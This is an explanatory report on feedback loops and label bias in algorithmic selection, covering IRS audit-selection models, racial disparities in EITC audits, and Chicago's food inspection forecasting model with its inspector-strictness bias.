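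Operational audits mostly examine returns that someone had a reason to suspect, so analysts need to correct the results before using them to represent taxpayers in general. They can do this using random audits of the same type of return. Suppose operational audits find errors in 60% of claims for a credit and random audits find them in 30%. The operational rate is then about twice the rate for all claims, and analysts can adjust for that. But the fewer random audits there are, the less precisely they can estimate the adjustment. The gap can also change from year to year as the IRS changes which returns it targets.

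The plan therefore can't replace random audits, and it works best where the IRS still has plenty of them. It would do the most damage if the agency used operational results to cover a group with very few random audits.

The plan concerns estimates of the tax gap, and adding operational results to those estimates would not by itself create a feedback loop in DIF. But the IRS also uses NRP data to update its selection models. If staff stored the combined results in one file without recording each one's source, a later model could learn from the agency's past choices without anyone deciding that it should.

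### What random audits miss

Even when returns are chosen at random, auditors may not find everything wrong with them. The IRS uses a method called detection controlled estimation to estimate what they miss. It compares different auditors' results on the same types of income, allowing for other differences between the cases, and estimates what a hypothetical "best" auditor would have found. For example, if that auditor would find $10,000 of unreported rent where a typical one finds $6,000, the method raises the typical result by two-thirds.

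For tax years 2014 to 2016, the adjustment raised the official estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the higher figure is right, auditors found only about 52% of the missing tax.

Sole proprietors' income is particularly hard to check because the IRS gets little or no information about much of it from employers, banks or other third parties. Taxpayers misreport about 55% of such income, compared with only about 1% of income for which third parties send substantial information. The adjustment raised the estimate for sole proprietors from $34 billion to $80 billion.

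GAO explains that the adjusted figure could be too low or too high. If no examiner can detect a certain kind of evasion, the best examiner's results won't include it. If some examiners wrongly report errors, the method may carry their mistakes over to other cases. The method also generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of entry, which is harder with a sample of 4,000. Testing the results in the field is difficult too, because the IRS can't audit the same taxpayer twice.

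In one pilot, the IRS had its usual examiners review a sample of returns with incomes above $30 million, and separately had specialists in very wealthy taxpayers review the same returns. The specialists generally identified different potential issues, which suggests that the usual examiners overlook whole categories of problem. The adjustment can't account for issues that the usual examiners never detect.

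Even a perfect adjustment would correct only the national total. It wouldn't show which taxpayers hid the other $133 billion, so a model trained on the audits' findings would still learn from many returns that examiners wrongly passed as correct. If examiners can't trace income through layers of partnerships, for example, the model may learn that such returns are low-risk. More random audits by the same examiners would reinforce this error, so the remedy here is better-trained examiners or specialist auditors.

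### Models trained without audit results

Some of the IRS's newer models avoid the feedback loop in another way, by using no labels. The four that TIGTA reviewed all use unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in tax returns without data on which returns were wrong.

| Model | What it does | What the IRS knew about its results |
|---|---|---|
| Individual return classification | Suggests the three most suspicious issues on each return that DIF has picked | It did well enough in a trial against manual review for the IRS to adopt it, but there was no continuing comparison |
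| Individual return selection | Would choose which individual returns to audit | Pilot results only |
| Line Anomaly Recommender | Helps choose returns of companies with $10 million to $250 million in assets, for new auditors to work on | No specific data on the audits it led to |
| Large Partnership Compliance | Helps choose large partnerships to audit | 82 audits under way, with no results yet |

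The classification model calculates an expected amount for each line a taxpayer fills in, and gives a higher risk score to lines where the reported amount differs more from it. The company model works much the same way. A café owner whose sales look normal but whose ingredient costs are three times the usual level would stand out, even if the IRS had never audited a café.

One advantage of this approach is that the training data doesn't depend on whom the IRS audited before, because the individual models learn from nearly all returns, excluding only those suspected of identity theft. The models also learn from the current year's returns, while research audits take years to complete. The IRS published its tax gap estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, six years after the last year it covered.

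But how unusual an entry is doesn't establish whether it is honest. GAO estimated that 65% of sole proprietors underreport their income, so a model that learns what is normal from their returns may treat underreporting as normal. It could then rate an honest return as more unusual than a dishonest one, and it has no way to detect this error without audit results.

The pilot of the individual return selection model shows how hard it can be to say whether a model is better. TIGTA reports that the model would bring in more tax per hour of audit work than existing methods, but with a higher no-change rate. This can happen when a model finds larger amounts in fewer audits. Suppose the old method selects 100 audits that take ten hours each, and 70 of them find an average of $5,000. That is $350 an hour, with a no-change rate of 30%. If a new model's 100 audits take just as long and 50 of them find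 an average of $10,000, the agency collects $500 an hour, but half of the audits fall on people who owed nothing more.

The better choice depends on how much the agency values sparing compliant taxpayers an audit. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model. Even if it had deployed it, the IRS could not have chosen audits by the model's scores alone, because a former Treasury Secretary had told the agency not to raise audit rates above historical levels for households with incomes below $400,000.

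TIGTA's main criticism was that the IRS lacked an adequate process for showing whether its deployed models were better than the methods they replaced. Before deployment, the IRS had tested the two individual models in pilots with random samples and controls, and others on past audit results. Past results exist only for returns that earlier methods led someone to audit, so a test that uses them misses any good picks a new model makes among unaudited returns.

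### Should audit results go back into the models?

TIGTA recommended that the IRS use audit results to monitor its models and keep refining them. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. The advice is right for monitoring, because the agency can't know whether an anomaly score is related to unpaid tax unless it checks some scores against what auditors found.

Refining the models with those results is riskier. TIGTA suggested, for example, that if auditors consistently find nothing on an issue that the classification model recommends, the IRS should change the model to stop recommending it. That would save time at first. But if a change in the law later made false claims on that issue common, few auditors would look for them because the model no longer recommended the issue, and the IRS would get little evidence that the model was out of date. This is the sort of feedback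 loop that unsupervised training avoided.

TIGTA also advised the IRS to identify productive issues that auditors had added themselves and train the model to find them, which offers some protection. Auditors can ignore the model's three suggestions or add other issues, so their choices provide some evidence about issues the model didn't suggest. The amount of evidence depends on how often they do this. If most auditors check only the three suggested issues, the IRS will have plenty of results on those and almost none on the rest of the return, even though it counts the whole return as audited.

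As a precaution, the staff who review the returns picked by the company model don't see its scores, so a high score can't influence their judgement directly. The same precaution can't work for the individual classification model, because its purpose is to show auditors where to look.

Timing causes a different distortion. IRS managers told TIGTA that audits that end with no change tend to close sooner than those that find something. Suppose that half of all audits will end with no change, and that 80% of these close within a year, compared with 40% of the others. Two-thirds of the results available after a year will then show no change. A model retrained on those results would underestimate how often the audits it picks find something. The company audits that closed in fiscal year 2023 took more than a year on average, so the IRS would have to either wait before using audit results or correct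 for the cases still open.

The IRS could follow TIGTA's advice and still keep the advantages of its separate research sample. It could use all its audit results to check how well the models' recommendations work, but retrain mainly on random audits or other audits with a known probability of selection. It could also have auditors examine a few randomly chosen issues that the model didn't recommend. In response to an earlier GAO recommendation, the agency was already doing a small check of this kind, reviewing a sample of partnership returns in which its model had found no risk. Such a review can reveal where the model underestimates risk, which audits of only the top-ranked returns would miss.

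### Fewer people and fewer results

The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), up from the ten it reported in August 2022, although some of the increase came from listing older systems for the first time. Forty-three dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were already in operation. In most of them, a model produces a risk score or recommends a case, and an official decides whether to audit or investigate.

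While the number of AI uses grew, the agency lost many of the people who build and check these systems. Between January and May 2025, its research division lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, about 10% of its staff. The team responsible for AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its employees and contractors.

Officials also told GAO that cuts to enforcement staff would mean fewer audits and therefore less data on their results. They feared the IRS might not have enough results to train new models reliably or to retrain existing ones after a change in tax law. One official said the agency might never deploy a model for ranking returns because the programme might have nobody to do the audits.

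How much this matters depends on which audits are lost. Losing operational audits would make every model harder to monitor, but only losing research audits would directly reduce the data used to train DIF. Research audits are vulnerable to cuts because they mainly produce information and the agency has cut them before when resources were short. If only 1,500 audits a year are drawn from all returns, even a modest further cut would be serious.

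The IRS lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reported in October that the agency had hired more than 4,000 people during the year, but that its headcount was mostly unchanged since those losses. In November, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reported TIGTA's finding that many experienced employees had left in the cuts. New auditors may overlook more than the people they replace. If so, the labels will become less accurate even if the number of audits recovers, and a model trained on them could register worse detection as better compliance.

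Record-keeping also remains weak. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a review of the IRS's AI risk management that TIGTA published on September 28, 2026. IRS staff said they had checked the quality of the data behind the agency's high-impact models, whose use calls for extra safeguards under federal rules. But only one of the five cases that TIGTA examined had any documentation of the tests. Managers acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, though TIGTA found that they had not made written procedures a priority.

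The IRS agreed to standardise its checks and record whether data are suitable for their purpose, and told TIGTA that it had done so. For a selection model, the record should include which audits supplied the labels and how likely each return was to be chosen for them. Without this, an analyst who takes over the model can't tell whether it learned from taxpayers in general or from those the IRS already suspected.

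In November 2026, Jim Clifford, an IRS official responsible for checking returns for fraud, described the agency's latest project, a pilot of an AI agent that helps staff with possible fraud cases. According to *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026), machine-learning models first pick out anomalies, and the IRS compares those returns with other data to identify the riskiest. The agent would then read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and hand it to an employee, who would make the decision. Clifford gave no date for deployment, but said the tool would spread to other parts of the agency if it succeeded.

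The agent doesn't choose whom to investigate, so it creates no new selection problem, but it could still affect the labels. If its summary omits a taxpayer's valid explanation and the employee relies on the summary, the IRS may record fraud where there was none, and a model trained on that result would learn the error. The IRS could measure this risk by having employees decide a random share of cases using the original letters instead of the agent's summaries, then comparing the outcomes with those of the other cases.

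## Do feedback loops explain why some taxpayers are audited more often?

The IRS's random audits help keep DIF from learning only about taxpayers it had already flagged. But most audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) come from a different system, the Dependent Database, which uses rules and risk scores to look for false claims, for example by checking whether claimants are entitled to claim a child. These audits account for much of a large racial gap in US audit rates. The evidence suggests that the gap comes mainly from what the agency chose to look for, although a feedback loop could have produced the same gap.

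Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, about 780,000 operational audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

### Measuring the gap without data on race

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They checked these probabilities against North Carolina voter records, which include race, for the about 2.5 million taxpayers they could match.

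They then estimated the gap in two ways. The first method splits each return between the two groups, so that a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. The second fits a straight line to the audit rate as the probability rises from zero to one, and takes the difference between the two ends. In large samples, the estimates relate to the true gap as follows:

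first estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

second estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

Here Y is 1 if the IRS audits the return, B is 1 if the taxpayer is Black, and b is the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black. The first estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same b. The second is too high if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher b more often. The North Carolina records suggest that both conditions hold, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others.

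Part of the gap in audit rates arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more than other people. But this explains only about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' main calculation. Between 70% and 73% arises because the IRS audits Black claimants more often than other claimants, although other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited about 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of other claimants. Among people who didn't claim the credit, the gap was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

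The researchers rule out that the IRS treated identical returns differently by race, because software selects most of these returns for audit and does not use race as an input. Differences in unpaid tax do not explain the gap either, because Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

### What the agency was looking for

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different rules for choosing whom to audit, using the random audits to see what each would have found. Each rule ranked the EITC returns and selected the top 1.45%, matching the actual audit rate for claimants.

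Two of the rules used the actual audit results, as if the IRS knew in advance what it would find. The other two used predictions from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The researchers trained it on random audits, using largely the same information the IRS has when it selects returns.

| Returns selected for audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
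|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total of underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total of underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Choosing audits to find overclaimed credits largely reproduces the IRS's racial gap in audit rates, while choosing them to find all underreported tax reverses it. These credits are refundable, so the government pays them even to people who owe no tax. According to government documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who aren't eligible for such credits. Elzayn and colleagues therefore attribute much of the gap to the IRS's focus on overclaimed credits, which they say Congress did not impose.

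The objective matters because the two groups tend to make different errors. The researchers estimate that 27% of Black claimants and 16% of other claimants wrongly claimed a dependant, usually a child. One likely reason is that Black Americans are less likely to be married, and the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. Disallowing a child can remove most of a credit but never more than the full credit, whereas the tax owed on hidden income has no such limit. The claimants who owe the most are often business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough to qualify, and they are disproportionately non-Black.

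Targeting total underreported tax would also make audits more expensive. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The change would raise the share of audits involving such business returns from 3% to 93% and increase total costs almost tenfold. The researchers estimate that the extra tax found would more than cover this, but the IRS might have to do fewer audits until it had enough trained staff.

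### Predicting the chance or the size of an error

A similar choice affects how audits are distributed across income levels. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) uses the same random audits to compare models that predict whether a taxpayer has underreported by more than $200 with models that predict the amount underreported.

Suppose return A has a 90% chance of a $500 error and return B has a 30% chance of a $20,000 error. A model that predicts the chance of an error would select A. A model that predicts the size of the error would select B, because its expected error is $6,000, compared with $450 for A. But if auditing A costs $23 and auditing B costs $370, A brings in about $20 for each dollar spent and B about $16. An agency that wants to collect the most per dollar spent will therefore audit A.

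When the models predicted whether a return contained an error, more flexible ones were more accurate but moved audits from high earners to people on lower and middle incomes. Predicting the size of the error instead moved audits strongly towards high earners and raised more revenue. Ranking returns by the amount found per dollar of audit cost sent nearly all audits to people with lower incomes, even when the model predicted amounts.

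Black and colleagues trained their models on random audits, so no earlier model's choices could have caused these shifts. The comparison probably understates how much tax high earners owe, because auditors miss some of their evasion. The results are also less consistent for race. Elzayn and colleagues made the same comparison among EITC claimants and found that predicting the chance of an error instead of its size raised Black claimants' audit rate relative to others' when the target was total tax, but lowered it when the target was overclaimed credits.

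### How much could a loop explain?

A biased objective and a feedback loop can both send auditors back to the same people, but they call for different remedies. With a biased objective, the model may predict its target well, and the problem is the target the agency chose. More random audits would help break a feedback loop but would not fix a biased objective, because a model trained on perfectly random data would still flag overclaimed credits if that was its target.

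The simulated credit model learned only from random audits and still produced a gap of 1.75 percentage points, close to the actual 1.96. A gap of roughly this size can therefore arise without a feedback loop.

A feedback loop may still have contributed to the IRS's own gap, because different mechanisms can produce similar numbers. The remaining 0.21 points don't measure a loop's effect, since the IRS's system differs from the simulation in other ways. The gap was similar in other years that the researchers examined between 2010 and 2018, which is evidence against a loop that was rapidly getting worse, but not against one that had already stabilized.

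In the simulation, 0.67 points of the gap come from the model's prediction errors. The other 1.08 points would remain even if the IRS could identify the largest overclaims perfectly. The model was more likely to wrongly select Black claimants than others, and less likely to miss those who belonged among the largest overclaims. Elzayn and colleagues found a similar pattern in the measure the IRS uses to predict whether someone has wrongly claimed a child.

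Some of these errors probably come from poor records. The father's identity is missing from the birth records of 53.6% of children claimed by Black taxpayers and 36.9% of those claimed by others. The records may therefore not link an unmarried father to his own child, and the racial gap in audit rates is particularly large among unmarried men who claim dependants. When the researchers removed from their model six inputs that were unevenly distributed by race, the model performed about as well and the gap shrank considerably. The IRS could make such improvements without changing its objective or its source of labels.

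### When silence counts as a violation

In 2014, the IRS conducted 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by mail. It asks the claimant for documents and generally disallows the claim if no reply arrives in time. About two-thirds of audits of claimants begin before the IRS pays the refund, which it then withholds until the audit ends.

*The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a million of these mail audits from 2008 to 2015. In just over 75% of them, the IRS disallowed the credit because the letter couldn't be delivered, the claimant didn't reply or the reply was inadequate. Only 15% ended with the claimant losing the whole credit and signing a form agreeing with the result. The sample left out the returns with the highest risk scores, so these percentages may not apply to all mail audits.

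Someone who knows that a claim is false has little reason to reply, but an eligible claimant may also fail to reply because she has moved, doesn't understand the letter or can't find proof of where her child lives. Guyton and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell how many of the people who lost the credit by not replying were eligible.

If the IRS uses these outcomes as labels, a model may learn to predict who will not answer a letter. Suppose that 30% of claimants in each of two groups are ineligible, and that 80% of group A reply but only 50% of group B do. Within each group, eligible and ineligible claimants are equally likely to reply. Suppose also that auditors judge every reply correctly and disallow the claim of anyone who doesn't reply.

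| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ineligible | 30% | 30% |
| Disallowed because no reply arrived | 20% | 50% |
| Disallowed after a reply | 24% | 15% |
| Recorded as wrong | 44% | 65% |

A model trained on these records would rate B as much riskier. If the IRS had been dividing its audits equally and now moved them all to B, its no-change rate would fall from 45.5% to 35%. The model would appear to have improved, although 30% of audits would still reach ineligible people.

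Random selection wouldn't solve this, because people would still fail to reply. New audits would keep finding the 65% that the model expected, so each round of retraining would seem to confirm the model's estimate. The original error is in the label, but greedy selection could end audits in A, which would make the error harder to discover.

### Do the IRS's models learn from unanswered letters?

Bryant and Huang (2023), in *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection*, suggest that IRS algorithms may learn to select people who struggle to get through an audit, and that these people may disproportionately be Black. They call this possibility a "doom loop", but present it as a hypothesis because they didn't know whether the IRS's algorithms worked that way. They also point out that random audits offer only partial protection, because about 15% of EITC claimants who were randomly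 audited between 2006 and 2008 failed to respond.

GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (May 2024) provides more evidence. From 2009 until 2024, the Dependent Database contained a scoring model that used patterns in past audits to predict whether an audit would end in "change" or "no change". The IRS division responsible counts an unanswered audit as a "change" if the audit began before the refund went out. In fiscal years 2017 to 2022, between 25% and 36% of audits selected by the Dependent Database closed because the taxpayer did not respond.

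These facts make it plausible that the old model learned from unanswered letters, but they don't prove it. GAO doesn't specify whether the IRS left unanswered audits out of the training data, or whether it retrained the model on results from audits the model had chosen. Officials said they planned to test their pilot models with and without data from non-response audits, so the agency was at least considering using those results as labels.

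GAO documents a more direct link in the tool that plans how many audits of each type to do each month. The tool uses past results, including how often audits ended in no change and how often people responded. A type of claim that produces many unanswered letters can therefore look productive to audit again. GAO warned that this could lead the IRS to select people unlikely to reply instead of people who had broken the rules, but it didn't measure how often this happened.

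IRS research has found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. But officials told GAO that past research didn't suggest that many of the people who failed to reply were eligible. They estimated that non-response exaggerates noncompliance by a similar amount for Black taxpayers and others. If they are right, these labels would make all claimants look less compliant without adding much to the racial gap.

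Other parts of the system, by contrast, don't learn from new data at all. GAO found that some risk scores in the Dependent Database differed by sex and that the IRS hadn't updated them since 2001. Scores left unchanged for more than 20 years can be badly wrong, but the results of the audits they help choose aren't being fed back into them.

Audits that start with the system's rules also leave most claimants unexamined. In the 2023 version of their study, Guyton and colleagues report that an average of 78% of EITC returns between 2008 and 2015 received no risk score because the rules hadn't flagged them. The IRS didn't consider these returns for this type of audit, so the audits produced no labels for them.

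Audits also change who claims the credit. In the 2019 version of their paper, Guyton and colleagues found that in the year after an audit, self-employed people were about 30% less likely to claim it than similar people the IRS hadn't audited, and wage earners were about 50% less likely. Many may have stopped because they weren't eligible. But if an eligible person loses a claim by default and stops claiming, later audits of claimants can't correct the record.

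### What the IRS changed

The IRS acknowledged the racial gap in May 2023 and then cut the number of EITC audits. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the division that handles most of them started 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a 53% drop.

Such a cut can narrow the overall gap without making selection fairer. If it had applied evenly to all claimants in 2014, the ratio of Black taxpayers' audit rate to that of other taxpayers would have fallen from 2.9 to about 2.2, using Elzayn and colleagues' lower estimates. Among claimants alone, the ratio would have stayed at 2.9.

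The IRS also replaced the old scoring model in 2024. In a pilot, the new model chose largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate. But GAO reported that the new model still selected many returns whose audits ended by default, because the claimant didn't reply, sent too little evidence or never signed the final report. The lower no-change rate might be partly due to worse communication with claimants rather than better detection of false claims.

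The agency has also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' missing Social Security numbers, which greatly reduced the gaps in its data on mothers. Many fathers' numbers are still missing, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white ones.

Two further pilots use machine learning. One tests a model against the Dependent Database at finding ineligible claims. The other looks for false business expenses on returns that claim refundable credits, which tests part of Elzayn and colleagues' proposal. The IRS expected the first results from the business expense pilot in June 2025. The other pilot began in fiscal year 2025, and the IRS expected its first results about a year later.

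When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had no final results on racial disparities under the new scoring model and had set no target for reducing them. It planned to wait until most of the audits had closed. In July 2026 GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open, although the latest IRS replies it listed were from January 2025. Neither watchdog gives audit rates by race under the new model, so their reports don't show whether the gap among claimants has narrowed.

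GAO recommended calculating the no-change rate with and without audits that ended by default. In the two-group example, leaving out people who didn't reply would give both groups a no-change rate of 70%, showing that the apparent difference in risk came entirely from non-response. Real figures would be harder to interpret, because ineligible people may be less likely to reply. The IRS could contact a random sample of non-responders by phone or in person to find out how many were eligible.

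## What has happened where models schedule food inspections?

The feedback loop is weaker in food inspection than in tax because a city health department usually has to inspect every restaurant eventually, while the IRS never audits most returns. If a model wrongly ranks a restaurant as safe, the inspection happens late, but its findings can still correct the next model. Chicago's model, the best-documented example, had a different weakness, in that its predictions depended more on the inspector than on the restaurant.

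### How Chicago's model worked

In 2015, Chicago's health department began using a selection model to help schedule food inspections. It had about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food businesses. The model predicted whether an inspector would record a critical violation, an immediate health hazard such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. One critical violation is enough to fail an inspection, and about 15% of inspections find at least one, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*.

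The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into the probability of a violation, p. Raising an input with weight w by one unit multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e^w. The city's analysts set the weights using 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014.

Ten of the 16 inputs described the business and its surroundings. They covered critical and serious violations at the last inspection, the time since then, the age of the business, its alcohol and tobacco licences, the day's high temperature, and nearby burglaries, sanitation complaints and requests for new rubbish bins. The other six showed which of six groups the inspector belonged to.

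The city tested the model on 1,637 inspections that the department had carried out in its usual order in September and October 2014. Analysts sorted them by risk score and worked out when inspectors would have found each violation. Inspectors had found 141 of the 258 businesses with critical violations, or 55%, in the first half of the period. Using the model's order, they would have found 178, or 69%, in the first half of the inspections, and would have found violations about seven days earlier on average.

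This test avoids a weakness of testing a tax model on past audits, because the city had a result for every business it ranked. But it assumes that a violation found in late October would also have been there in early September. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) question this assumption in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*. In 8,783 inspections of restaurants from the 51 most common chains, they found that two temperature-related violations were more frequent in warmer months. Results also varied widely around the seven-day average, and the model's order would have delayed the discovery of some violations.

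### Why the loop is weaker, and when it returns

Chicago aimed to inspect most food businesses twice a year, and lower-risk ones once a year or every two years. The law required the city to inspect all of them (Smart Chicago Collaborative, *The City of Chicago unveils predictive analytics model to find foodborne illness*), so the model changed only the order of the visits. Kannan and colleagues conclude that this lowers the risk of a feedback loop.

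Delay still matters because customers keep eating at a restaurant with a hazard until someone finds it. If all 258 businesses in Chicago's test had been in violation throughout the two months, finding the violations 7.4 days earlier would have prevented about 1,900 restaurant-days of exposure. A model that ranks a dangerous kitchen too low increases exposure by delaying its inspection.

When inspectors can't finish their list, changing its order also changes which businesses they inspect at all. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes a large city where inspectors were supposed to visit every establishment at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them. Of the 29 health departments interviewed for the paper, 76% were behind on their inspections. If a department can make only 40% of its visits and always starts with the highest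 scores, it is using greedy selection, and it never gets labels for businesses that stay at the bottom of the list.

A model can guard against this by raising a business's score the longer it waits. Chicago's model did this only slightly, raising the odds of a violation by 10% with each extra year since the last inspection. At that rate, a restaurant paired with the group of inspectors who recorded the fewest violations would have to wait 29 years longer to match the score of an identical restaurant paired with the group who recorded the most. The city's director of food protection also used expert judgement to draw up the schedule. A firm limit on how long any business can wait would be a stronger safeguard.

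### Strict inspectors or dirty kitchens?

To protect inspectors' identities, the city sorted them into six groups with similar records of finding critical violations and named the groups after Chicago's train lines.

| Inspector group | Inspections in the training data | Hit rate | Odds of a violation multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 4.7 |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 2.6 |
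| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 1.2 |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | 0.8 |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | 0.5 |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | 0.3 |

By comparison, a critical violation at the last inspection multiplied the odds by at most about 1.5. If a restaurant's other characteristics give it a 10% chance of a critical violation, pairing it with the Purple group raises the prediction to 34%, while the Brown group lowers it to 3%.

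Descriptions of the model differ on which inspector it takes as an input. Kannan and colleagues say it is the group that last inspected the restaurant, whereas the City of Chicago lists it as the inspector assigned. Under either description, two equally clean kitchens can get very different scores, because the score depends on how strict the previous inspector was in the first case and predicts what the next inspector will write down in the second.

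In the 2014 test, the model put all 99 businesses paired with the Purple group of inspectors among the first 234 inspections. Inspectors had found critical violations at 43 of the 99. This would be excellent targeting if Purple inspectors happened to cover the dirtiest kitchens.

*Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) checked whether the gap between inspector groups came from the inspectors or the kitchens by looking at businesses that more than one group had inspected. At these businesses, Purple inspectors recorded critical violations in 40.2% of visits and Brown inspectors in 2.5%, almost the same as their overall rates. It was also much more common for a Purple inspector to find a violation after a Brown inspector had found none than the reverse. The city didn't assign inspectors at random, so some of the gap could still reflect differences between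 kitchens, but most of it appears to come from the inspectors.

An inspector with a low citation rate may be missing problems, but Singh and colleagues point out that some inspectors may instead help an owner fix a problem on the spot without citing it. The label is the same in both cases, so a model is trained as if the kitchen had been clean.

The model therefore learned to predict inspectors' strictness as well as restaurants' hygiene. As with unanswered audit letters, the error is in the labels, so neither retraining the model nor choosing restaurants at random would correct it. The city would have to measure how strict its inspectors are, for example by assigning them to restaurants at random or by sending two inspectors separately to the same kitchen.

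### What did the model gain in use?

The seven-day improvement comes from a simulation. Once the model was in use, nobody could know when each restaurant would have been inspected without it. Kannan and colleagues compared hit rates before and after the start of 2015, using about 50,000 routine inspections and 17,000 inspections prompted by complaints. They expected complaint inspections to find no more violations than before if the model was helping inspectors catch problems sooner.

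Hit rates rose for both kinds of inspection. City staff said the rise could be due to changes they made after feedback from the state health department, and better training may also have made inspectors stricter. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the model found violations sooner. The city could have tested this by using the model's order for a random half of its inspectors and the usual order for the rest.

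The simulated gain may be partly illusory because the model scheduled strict inspectors' visits earlier. That makes recorded violations appear sooner without necessarily reaching the most dangerous kitchens first. The schedule might also be impractical, since the strict "Purple" inspectors would have to do most of their visits in the first weeks while other inspectors waited.

Chicago also tried FINDER, a system that used Google users' searches and locations to flag restaurants that might be making people ill. Between November 2016 and March 2017, 52.3% of the inspections it prompted found a critical violation, compared with 22.7% of routine ones. But FINDER prompted only 132 inspections, which caught about 69 violators, while 9,495 routine inspections caught about 2,155. FINDER's higher rate is weak evidence that it protected more people, because routine inspections have to cover every business.

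### Who gets protected sooner

Singh and colleagues also looked at how the model's schedule would affect customers in different parts of Chicago. For each of the city's nine regions, they calculated the average time until inspectors found a critical violation. They then measured how unequal a schedule was by adding up the regions' distances from the city average:

d = |μ₁ − μ| + |μ₂ − μ| + … + |μ₉ − μ|

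Here μ₁ to μ₉ are the regional averages and μ is the average for the whole city. A schedule that finds violations equally quickly in every region has a d of zero.

They applied this to 16 periods of 60 days each. Under the department's usual schedule, the average time to find violations in every region was close to the city average. Under the model's schedule, inspectors would have found violations sooner than average in four regions and later in five, with delays of at least ten days in two of those five. The North and Far North sides gained the most, while the Northwest, West, Southwest and Far Southwest sides were worse off.

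The pattern matches where each group of inspectors worked. About 98% of the Purple group's inspections were in the centre, the North Side and the Far North Side, and 80% of the Brown group's were in the four western and southwestern regions that lost out. Much of the advantage came from moving a favoured region's inspections earlier as a whole, and less from identifying its most dangerous kitchens.

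Singh and colleagues also expected racial disparities because Chicago is highly segregated, but they found only small differences by race or income. They treat this as a null result. They assumed that a restaurant's customers live nearby, so they may have missed real differences.

They then tested six remedies. The first four retrain the model, and the last two change only how the city uses it.

| Remedy | Result |
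|---|---|
| Remove the inspector groups from the inputs | Smaller gaps between groups, but no clear improvement between regions |
| Limit how closely scores can track the inspector groups | Brown moves to about the average, but large regional gaps remain |
| Require equal treatment of the three stricter groups and the three more lenient ones | Regional gaps similar to the previous remedy, but less even between the six groups |
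| Combine several models so that any possible group gets a proportionate benefit | About as good as limiting how closely scores track the groups |
| Keep the original model, but ignore the inspector groups when scoring | Smaller gaps, with Purple still first and Brown last |
| Rank each group's inspections separately | Almost no gap between Purple and Brown, and a much smaller one between the North and Northwest sides |

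Removing the inspector groups from the model's inputs doesn't fully remove their effect on its scores, because other inputs carry some of the same information. For example, a strict inspector's citation becomes part of a restaurant's record of past violations, which raises the restaurant's score.

Ranking each group's inspections separately works better because it compares restaurants whose inspectors are similarly strict. It also keeps each group's daily workload the same. Of the six remedies, the two that changed how the city used the model best balanced speed with equal treatment of regions.

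Even so, neither corrects the labels. Singh and colleagues suspect that some kitchens the Brown group passed need more attention than many that the Purple group cited. If so, ranking within groups makes the timing fairer, but a lenient inspector's records can still hide serious problems.

### What customers' reviews add

Customers visit restaurants far more often than inspectors do, so their reviews might reveal problems between inspections. Kang, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Where Not to Eat*, using 152,000 Yelp reviews of Seattle restaurants and about 13,000 inspections. A model using the words in the reviews was 83% accurate at telling restaurants with severe violations from those with none, compared with 72% for a model using only past inspections.

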